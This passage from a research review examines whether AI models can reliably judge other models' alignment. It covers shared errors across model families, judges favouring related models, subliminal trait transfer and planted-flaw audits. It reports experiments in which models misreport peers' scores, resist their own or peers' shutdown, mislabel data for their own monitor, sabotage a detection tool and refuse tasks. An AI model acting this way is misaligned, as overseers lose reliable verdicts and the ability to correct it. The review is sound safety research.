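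They also simulated 20 firms that used AI models to screen job applicants, with each firm inviting the top quarter to an interview. If the firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no invitations. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm should reject. This share was somewhat higher when the firms used only the newest model from each of five AI companies, so using the latest models from different companies didn't make decisions more varied than choosing models at random.

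An alignment verdict is partly a prediction, and models from different companies make similar errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the models' shared faults, because error was measured as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three models. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors on every toss.

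### Lower correlation, but about as many shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces false agreement, in which both models accept a false claim. They used 15 models with downloadable weights from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models assessed claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews.

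The study measured each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other was the output of a probe, a simple classifier that uses patterns in the model's internal activity to separate true claims from false ones. Two models could process a claim quite differently and still give the same answer, so the probes might have revealed independence between models that their written answers did not show.

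The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, while both text outputs in a pair accepted 13.3%. The probes did better only because each was more accurate.

The comparison between families used the internal readings from two kinds of probe. One takes the difference between a model's average activity on true and false claims, and the other fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier.

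| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Changing family lowered the correlation with both probes. False agreement fell by about a point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the five families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Leaving out those two families removed the difference in accuracy, but the benefit of a different family was still at most one point.

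Pairing judges from different families reduces false agreement only slightly, because two judges that each miss many false claims will miss some of the same ones by chance, whatever their families. In the three remaining families, with the difference-of-averages probe, this chance overlap was 4.9% of false claims within families and 5.1% across them. Correlation added another 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them, so removing it would have left about half of the false agreement. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

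This evidence about AI judges is indirect, because the probes gave single yes-or-no readings, whereas a judge in an alignment assessment reads long transcripts and explains its conclusions. The two probes in each pair also learned from the same labelled examples, which could have led them to share some errors. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes on separate halves of the examples, the correlation between logistic probes fell by 0.04, but false agreement did not change.

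Gorbett and colleagues also ran their check with pairs of opposite claims, which makes it possible to calculate a minimum rate of shared errors without an answer key. On three of their datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2–11% were. No similar count gives a useful maximum, because consistent errors can't be distinguished from correct answers without an answer key.

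The same models' internal activity can help locate the shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar datasets. The detector worked as well with one model's activity as with both. A stronger probe, trained simply to tell true claims from false ones, did best in these tests, scoring 0.90. On new datasets the detector's score fell to about 0.65.

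### Choosing judges by how differently they write

A more direct measure of difference might be a better guide to independence than the developer's name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes one based on file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so it can store two responses together more compactly if they have similar structure. The researchers measured how much space it saved, then removed the part they could predict from the responses' length and characters, which they estimated by scrambling each response and compressing it again.

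Researchers collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On every benchmark, pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed more in structure chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation between structural difference and shared mistakes was −0.22 after controlling for the models' capability and for differences in the meaning of their answers. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger models to measure meaning. Differences in meaning alone predicted little or no reduction in shared mistakes.

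Tieman and Markou also used their measure to choose panels, picking the 200 with the most varied answers from about 502,000 possible five-model panels. These panels' majority votes were wrong on 11.4 questions per 100, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels, and right on 72.4, compared with 71.6. But a developer that requires every judge to pass a model should care more about how often all the judges are wrong at once. In the panels chosen for variety, all five judges were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100.

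This method is useful for alignment mainly because it works from samples of each judge's writing, without an answer key. It is limited mainly by how few models differ enough from one another. Tieman and Markou found little variety to exploit even across 20 providers. They suspect this is because developers use similar data, architectures and training, and perhaps copy one another's models.

### When the judge reads another model's work

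Using a judge from a different family appears to help more when the judge assesses another model's reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions across nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the solver's overall accuracy. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

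Among the strongest model families tested, gains were largest when the checker came from a different family, smaller when it came from the same one, and close to zero when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted, whether or not they came from the same family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

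Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models have already checked their work once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses a mistake the first time will often miss it again, but a model from another family may catch it. The benefit of using another family's model was smaller on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

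These results fit better with those of Gorbett and colleagues than they first seem to. In one experiment the models assessed fixed claims that none of them had written. In the other they read worked solutions, which can lead a model with similar habits to repeat the solver's mistake. Alignment judges often read the judged model's own explanations, so the second experiment is closer to their work and is the best evidence here against premise 6. However, its problems all had definite answers, and no solver was trying to deceive the checker.

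Studies of how judges score related models find smaller and less consistent effects. In a test of child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges were modestly less likely to call a related model's response unacceptable, after controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tested whether AI agents act safely, replaced the related judge on a three-judge panel with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of behaviour the panel called safe changed by at most 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. But the other two judges stayed the same, which would have reduced the effect of any bias in the replaced judge.

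In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge, yet the two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. The similar rankings would be reassuring for a leaderboard, but the score can matter more in a release decision, because the developer wants to know whether one model is safe enough.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave other models in their family too much credit, especially on programming tasks, but two Llama judges gave theirs too little on health questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, medical judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average included the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much of the preference was for other models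 in the family.

### Lineage through training data

Two models can also be related because one was trained on the other's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two other developers' models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on the answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

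The bias score measures how much better a student does with its teacher as judge than it does on average with both judges. Suppose two students compete, and each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher does. Each student averages 50%, and its win rate with its own teacher is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%. The actual score was 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama.

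The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The judge favoured a student model two steps removed from it, built on another company's base model, nearly as much as it favoured a direct student. Sharing only a developer with the judge had little effect. A laboratory that trains its model on a competitor's outputs and then uses that competitor's model as a judge may therefore get lenient judgments.

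The judges' bias did not seem to depend on recognising their students' answers, because they did about as well as chance when Li, Sun and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. The answers did contain traces of the students' teachers, since a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the bias score for GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so it may be a bigger problem for the less clear-cut parts of an alignment verdict.

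Training data can also pass on traits that no one reading the data would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model, but mainly when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

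*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which affects its responses about animals and leaves slight traces in the numbers it writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers acquires the same shift and the preference for cats. The same direction has a different meaning in an unrelated model, so the numbers don't have this effect there. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

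More recent experiments show that a judge with a separately trained base model would be safer from hidden traits than one that shares the other model's origin, but not immune. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, changed the starting weights, the order of the training data, the data themselves, the size of the model and its architecture. Some transfer survived every change. When the teacher and student had started as the same Pythia model, the student had a stronger preference for the animal than any control in 97% of training runs. In those runs, its probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

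Two other training methods made unrelated models more vulnerable to picking up a teacher's traits. In one, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in one set of tests a shared origin did not consistently make transfer easier. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, not just its text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the other method, in which a teacher with a hidden trait helped select examples of preferred and rejected answers. Training on these examples passed the trait to different student models.

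The experiments by Tang and colleagues show that deleting every mention of a trait from the training data isn't enough to stop it from spreading. But most of the experiments used very small models and harmless preferences for animals, so a disposition to excuse misaligned models might not spread as easily.

### What a change of lineage can remove

The experiments point to several common causes of failure, and removing one may leave the others. The table shows the likely effect of changing each part of a judge's lineage separately.

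| Common cause | Different developer | Different data | Different architecture | Different training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | Rarely removes it | Removes some errors | Leaves it | Corrects some errors |
| Text written by other models | Not reliable | Removes it if the data exclude such text | Weakens hidden traits | Leaves most of it |
| Shared training methods | Rarely removes it | Helps if the fault is in the examples | Leaves it | Removes it if the new objective rewards different behaviour |
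| Shared human raters | Helps if the raters and instructions differ | Helps if the ratings come from different people | Leaves it | Removes it if checked results replace ratings |
| Goals useful to almost any agent | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them | May weaken them |

Competing developers collect much of the same public web text, including its mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from competing developers about 300 writing systems and found that their errors were biased in almost the same directions, which it attributes to the web text they shared. Changing the architecture would not help much, because the new model would still learn from that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that some errors arise simply from fitting a model to the patterns of language, though a particular architecture can add more. *Language Model Behavioral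 Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that language models go through similar stages as they learn, even if they differ in all three respects.

Training a judge on different data can remove particular errors. If the web often presents a form of manipulation as politeness, a developer could leave those passages out of the training data or add examples that label the manipulation correctly, but the developer would have to know about the problem first. If somebody can check the results, training on them can also correct a false belief.

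**Text written by other models** is the cause that a separate lineage could remove most completely. The judge would need a base model of different origin and training data with no text from the judged model, its ancestors or other models trained on their outputs. Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee this, because developers often don't disclose their data and the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. A different architecture makes some hidden traits less likely to pass to the judge, but ordinary falsehoods can pass to any model that learns from the text.

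A judge with a different developer and architecture might still miss bad behavior if it was trained in a similar way to the model it judges. Suppose two laboratories reward their models for passing automated software tests, and both models learn to rig the tests. If each comes to treat rigging as normal work, neither will report it when judging the other. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models from four families on insecure code, and in all four the training also affected answers that had nothing to do with code. In the example of the rigged tests, rewarding the judge for exposing them might remove the problem, but a new reward that the judge could also game would only replace it with another.

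Developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers. If raters at two companies tend to prefer confident explanations, both companies' models may learn to give such explanations and to trust them. Hiring different raters helps only if they don't share the preference. The judge's test results may not reveal the fault, because people with the same preference may have written the answer key. Developers can avoid using raters by training on results that nobody has to rate, such as whether a proof passes a computer check, but these cover only part of what an alignment judge has to assess.

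An agent can pursue most goals better if it keeps running, keeps its present goals and gains resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A judge and the model it judges could therefore both prefer to avoid retraining, even if they come from different developers and model families. Using different data or a different architecture would not remove this incentive, though a training objective that produced narrow, short-term goals might weaken it.

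However, two models can share a goal without wanting to help each other achieve it. Two companies bidding for one contract both want to win, and neither has a reason to improve the other's bid. A judge that cares only about its own survival might gain by failing a competitor. A judge would have a motive to pass a misaligned model if it expected something in return or cared about what happened to other AI systems, and either could be true even if the two models came from different developers.

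### Building a judge with a separate lineage

A developer would have to train a judge from scratch to remove as many of these causes as possible. The judge would need training data that excludes text from models related to the judged model, ratings from different people following different instructions, and rewards different from those used to train the judged model. Independent records would have to confirm all of this. Even then, the judge would learn from human writing and might develop goals useful to any agent.

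A judge trained without AI-written text might also be worse at judging alignment. One way to exclude such text is to use only documents from before language models became common, but the judge would then know very little about how modern AI agents behave. It might miss ordinary signs of misalignment that a judge from the same family as the judged model would catch.

A developer may not need a completely separate judge, though. Like the second compiler in Wheeler's check, an AI judge only has to lack the faults that would make it miss the problem in question. If a laboratory suspects that an older model passed a hidden trait to its successor through training data, a judge from a separately trained family with no data from that older model would be useful, even if both families were trained on the same encyclopaedias. But if the suspected fault comes from those encyclopaedias, changing families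 is unlikely to help, and the laboratory would do better to run an experiment whose result doesn't depend on either model's training data.

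## Experiments on whether AI judges protect other AI systems

The last two sections covered unintentional errors. Premise 3 also covers deliberate ones, in which a judge detects a problem with a model and passes the model anyway. Researchers can test for this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the consequences of the verdict. If a judge gives higher marks when it is told that a low mark means shutdown, its marks no longer depend only on the work.

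### A score that decides whether a peer survives

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., ICML 2026) reported tests of eight models from six developers: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional AI company on a routine task that, if done honestly, would get another AI agent (the peer) shut down. The instructions didn't mention protecting the peer. All eight models sometimes protected it anyway, by misreporting its performance, interfering with the shutdown, trying to save a copy of it, or behaving well only when they expected monitoring.

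*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, describes two of the scenarios that are close to an AI judge's job. In one, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if it scores below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that should fail. In the other, the model grades a year of financial data from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, and a C means shutdown. The model also sees records of how well it has worked with the peer before, which give the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

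Models protected cooperative peers more often than uncooperative ones, but they protected both. Potter and colleagues report rates as high as 99%, though that figure is weak evidence of how models score their peers. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some of the most extreme results came from scenarios where the model could stop the shutdown directly, which Gemini 3 Flash did for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes GPT 5.2's misreporting as consistent but moderate. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer over the threshold.

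Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeals process. Dietrich points out that a model that overrules its instructions is hard to control, but an open refusal at least lets the operator respond. The developer then knows that it has no verdict, which it would not realize if the judge had inflated the peer's score.

The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues told the replicators that their own rerun of Gemini 3 Flash, with the same set-up, had also given different figures. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. More reasoning raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for Kimi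 K2.5 and GPT 5.2, so the 99.7% figure should not be treated as fixed.

Models from six developers showed the tendency, so it does not come from one company's training. The replicators have indirect evidence on whether a model would protect a competitor's system as readily as one from its own developer. They replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score, and across four models they found no significant difference between the two conditions. With about 50 runs per condition, they could have missed a modest difference, but if a judge will change its scores to protect a person, the peer's developer probably has little effect on them.

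A second ICML paper, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, separates judging oneself from judging a peer. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) made decisions about their own shutdown, about their own shutdown with a peer present, and about a peer's shutdown. The presence of a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Protecting the peer also appeared as a distinct behaviour, but the models' responses ranged from covert resistance through open refusal to full compliance. Testing a judge alone may therefore reveal little about how it will act among other agents.

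### Judges who know what their label is for

A judge may also care more about how its verdict will affect later models than about the model it is judging. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused either to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to maintain a political surveillance system. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the right answer was always no.

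The prompt had three versions, which differed by one sentence. In the standard version, the judge was told that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. In the reversed version, it was told that they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" to train that behaviour out. The third version omitted the sentence. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls with the standard version, 16.7% with the reversed version and 27.8% without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with the standard version and 3.3% with the reversed version.

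The transcripts never changed, so a blind spot cannot explain this. Lynch and colleagues quote reasoning in which judges acknowledge that the model refused, then argue that reporting the refusal would make future models worse.

Judges from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard version: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence against premise 6, since a competitor's model may not share the values that lead a developer's own judge to mislabel. But Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and searched less hard for subjects that might lead the other judges to mislabel.

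The effect also appeared when a model carried out a full audit before giving its label. With the standard consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, the three models made no such errors in 30 audits.

These judges were protecting refusals that many people would approve of, not covering for a dangerous model. Still, developers need accurate answers to factual questions, and a judge that lies for a good cause has decided for itself which causes are good. Lynch and colleagues also found a model that secretly sabotaged a training experiment it objected to. They worry that an agent could sabotage an experiment and a judge that shares its objection could decline to report it.

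A smaller shift can happen without any such argument. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues collected 18,240 judgments from three judges on 1,520 responses, ranging from safe to openly harmful. The judges were more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the retraining or decommissioning of the model being judged. At worst, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative decline of 30%, which implies a drop from about 33% to 23%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. It is unclear whether the judges had a motive to protect the model, since a teacher may also, without deciding to, mark a borderline essay more kindly when the pupil's place at the school depends on it.

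AI judges have the most room to be lenient toward other AI systems when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is in judgments of alignment. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new model should replace an existing one, and checked whether the verdict changed when the judge was the model to be replaced. Most models often changed their verdict, though a Claude Sonnet model did so only 3.5% of the time. The bias was strongest when the new model was only slightly better.

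Self-interest may be a stronger motive than concern for a peer. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents label transcripts for training a probe that looks for signs of deception. The agents mislabelled 21% of deceptive transcripts when the probe would monitor the agents themselves, compared with 7% when it would monitor a peer or a human employee. A developer might avoid this by never letting a model help build its own monitor, but that is harder if the model believes, as some of the Claude judges did, that its labels will shape future versions of itself.

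### A model that weakened a tool for catching cheats

The researchers in these experiments supplied the motive, but in a case that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025, training had created it. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking, and it then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when they asked the model to help with code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work by producing a weaker detection tool. According to a summary by Failure First, the model attempted sabotage 12% of the time, and the resulting detector was 65% as effective as it should have been.

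Here, learning to cheat both made the model misaligned and led it to weaken oversight, which is the kind of common cause premise 4 requires. If a developer used the same flawed training tasks for a model and its judge, the judge could have a reason to hide the fault the training produced.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers used four models with downloadable weights, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. In some runs, they described the possible cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on invented documents about the cheats. All four models learned to cheat when given the prompts, but only the two Olmo models did when trained on the documents alone.

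Broader misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. In the twelve runs that Golechha and colleagues single out, each run's average rate across their misalignment tests ranged from 2% to 15%. Much of this misalignment came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run reached 71%. The test closest to Anthropic's sabotage finding measures whether a model will disrupt a monitor, and rates on it ranged from 1% to 18%.

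Two results differed more sharply from the original. Training on the invented documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before they had cheated at anything, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned. The comparison is not exact, because they used a stricter grader after finding that the original tests counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misalignment.

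A later and larger experiment at Anthropic also failed to find the sabotage. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks on which it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. But the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, and it seemed aligned whenever there was no clear grader. Learning to cheat can therefore produce a model that undermines its overseers or one that only pursues a high score, and nobody can yet predict which.

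### Role-play, concern for others, or a real disposition

The peer-preservation scenarios are artificial, and models may be playing the part that the story suggests. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) found some support for this reading. When they gave agents opportunities to scheme in four realistic settings, the rates of scheming were near zero, with a high of 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage ambition could raise the rates greatly, but text from real products' prompts rarely did. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind similarly found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal.

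Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use to operate agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often tried to save the peer. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. This small drop doesn't rule out role-play, because a model could keep playing a role after learning that the scenario is a test.

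Peter Wallich, who did not co-author the study, told WIRED that the term "model solidarity" is too anthropomorphic, according to The Slop. The replication supports his criticism, since models protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones. The original researchers had not claimed that the models acted out of solidarity. Fortune (2026) reports that their possible explanations included patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents, and Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause.

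Concern for others, learned from human writing or from safety training, best explains most of the evidence. It fits Claude Haiku's talk of an appeals process and two results from Zhang and colleagues. Agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when their memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They resisted at least as often when a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool instead of the agent, which solidarity among machines would not explain.

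Agents mislabelled transcripts three times as often when the probe would monitor the agents themselves, which looks like a tendency to protect themselves in particular. Training after the initial stage may not remove such tendencies. The replicators followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training and found that its total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). The model tried to save a copy of the peer less often, but it more often behaved well only when monitored.

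Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause, which is true for a developer deciding whether to trust a verdict today. But a developer looking for a remedy needs to know the cause. More realistic tests would eliminate role-play but not a real disposition to protect the judged system. Hiding that the judged system is an AI would counter loyalty to AI systems, but not a reluctance to get anybody fired.

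### Why a motive is worse than a blind spot

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, each containing one real flaw. Of these flaws, 980 would lead to a minor fix and 20 would lead the developer to withdraw a model. A judge with a blind spot that affects 5% of both groups misses 50 flaws, including one of the 20. A second judge reports all 980 minor flaws but hides the 20 serious ones. Its overall miss rate is only 2%, so by that measure it looks better than the first judge, even though it hides every flaw that would lead to a withdrawal.

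A blind spot can also cover dangerous cases by chance, as in the earlier example of manipulation mistaken for politeness. But it doesn't change, so researchers who find it can allow for it. A judge with a motive may behave well in tests and damage the tools that would expose it, as the agents did when they mislabelled data for their own monitor.

A more capable judge should have fewer blind spots, but if it has a motive, it will be better at working out which verdicts matter and at writing plausible reasons for them. Motives do not necessarily grow with capability. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the replicators found more peer-preservation in smaller models, though the trend was uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured self-preservation in 4% of runs for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates among their 15 models.

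A motive does not require shared lineage either. Almost any agent might want to avoid retraining, as the previous section explained, and every major developer trains its models on human stories about loyalty and trains them to avoid causing harm. The judged model need not have the motive itself, since a judge that dislikes shutting down any model would be lenient toward a misaligned one that lacked this reluctance. For motives, premise 3 is therefore stronger than the critics need, because one judge with the wrong disposition is enough, whatever model it assesses. Using a judge from a different developer helps only if the motive comes from something specific to the first developer's training, as it may have for the Claude judges.

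### Making the motive harmless

The easiest remedy is to hide from the judge which model it is judging or what its verdict will lead to. Dietrich, who is building a system in which several AI models rate political statements, proposes removing model names from everything the supervising model reads, though he has not tested this. He expects the supervisor to have trouble recognising a model from 100 to 300 words written in an assigned role, but an alignment judge may read thousands of pages, which could make the model easier to recognise. Hiding the consequences of the verdict looks more promising than hiding the name. For Mythos Preview, it cut wrong labels from 85.6% to 27.8%, though a capable judge can still guess what an alignment assessment is for.

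Clearer instructions also helped. When Lynch and colleagues stated that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%. However, it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to. That is tolerable, because a developer can send those cases to a person. In another version, which kept the original wording, the judges could choose "decline to label". Most Claude judges usually did, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

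A developer could also use the experiment as a routine check by showing a judge the same transcripts with opposite stated consequences and comparing the labels. This would expose a motive even if the developer didn't know the correct labels. The check fails if the judge realises it is being tested, or if its motive concerns something that neither version mentions.

Developers can also try to weaken a judge's motive to protect other AI systems. Zhang and colleagues found that agents blocked an outcome 24% of the time when it meant permanent deletion, but 12% of the time when it meant a restricted mode. Those outcomes affected the agents themselves, so the result may not carry over to agents judging other systems. Anthropic already tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. This might make retirement seem less drastic to a judge, though Kahn suggests that it might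 also teach Claude that preventing deletion is important.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried another remedy for motives that come from learning to cheat. They told the model during training that cheating on the tasks was acceptable, so that it would not associate cheating with being a bad model in general. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to Failure First. Golechha and colleagues tried a version of this and got less clear results.

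**Rewards for finding faults** would give the judge a competing motive. In training, a developer could reward the judge for every fault that an outside check confirms, so that the judge gains by exposing a model even if it would rather protect that model. Lynch and colleagues changed only what they told their judges and which answers they allowed, so their results do not show whether such a reward would outweigh a judge's other motives. The model that Qi and colleagues trained shows that rewards can come to dominate a model's behaviour, and how that can go wrong. A judge strongly motivated by the reward might invent faults, or provoke them as in the earlier honeypot example. Rewarding only confirmed faults would discourage invention, but it would train the judge only on faults that somebody can confirm, many of which researchers will have planted.

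## Audits with known answers: human and AI auditors compared

Researchers can count how often an auditor passes a misaligned model only if they know which models are misaligned. So they plant a flaw in a model themselves, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and compare the auditors' findings with the flaw they planted. The auditors investigate a whole model, which is much closer to judging whether it is aligned than the tasks in most of the earlier experiments, where judges marked exam answers or rated single actions.

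### How researchers plant a flaw and score an audit

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They chose 14 flaws, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and planted each flaw in two ways. The first was to train a model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the flaw, with a Claude model writing the assistant's side. The second was to train a model on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model of the same name had shown the flaw, and these descriptions were enough for the model to acquire it.

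The models often confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, then trained the models not to give them. The milder form used only cleaned-up answers, while the stronger form also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid. Two ways of planting each flaw and two ways of teaching concealment produced four versions of each flaw.

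The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses about the model's flaw. Another language model compared the guesses with the answer, and one match counted as a success. This scoring is generous, because a real safety team would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. Every model had a flaw, so the auditor never had to decide whether a model was flawed at all. AuditBench therefore measures how well an auditor searches for flaws, which is only part of reaching a verdict. Some of the other audits below include harmless models, so they also measure false alarms.

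### From human teams to automated auditors

Much of this work builds on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

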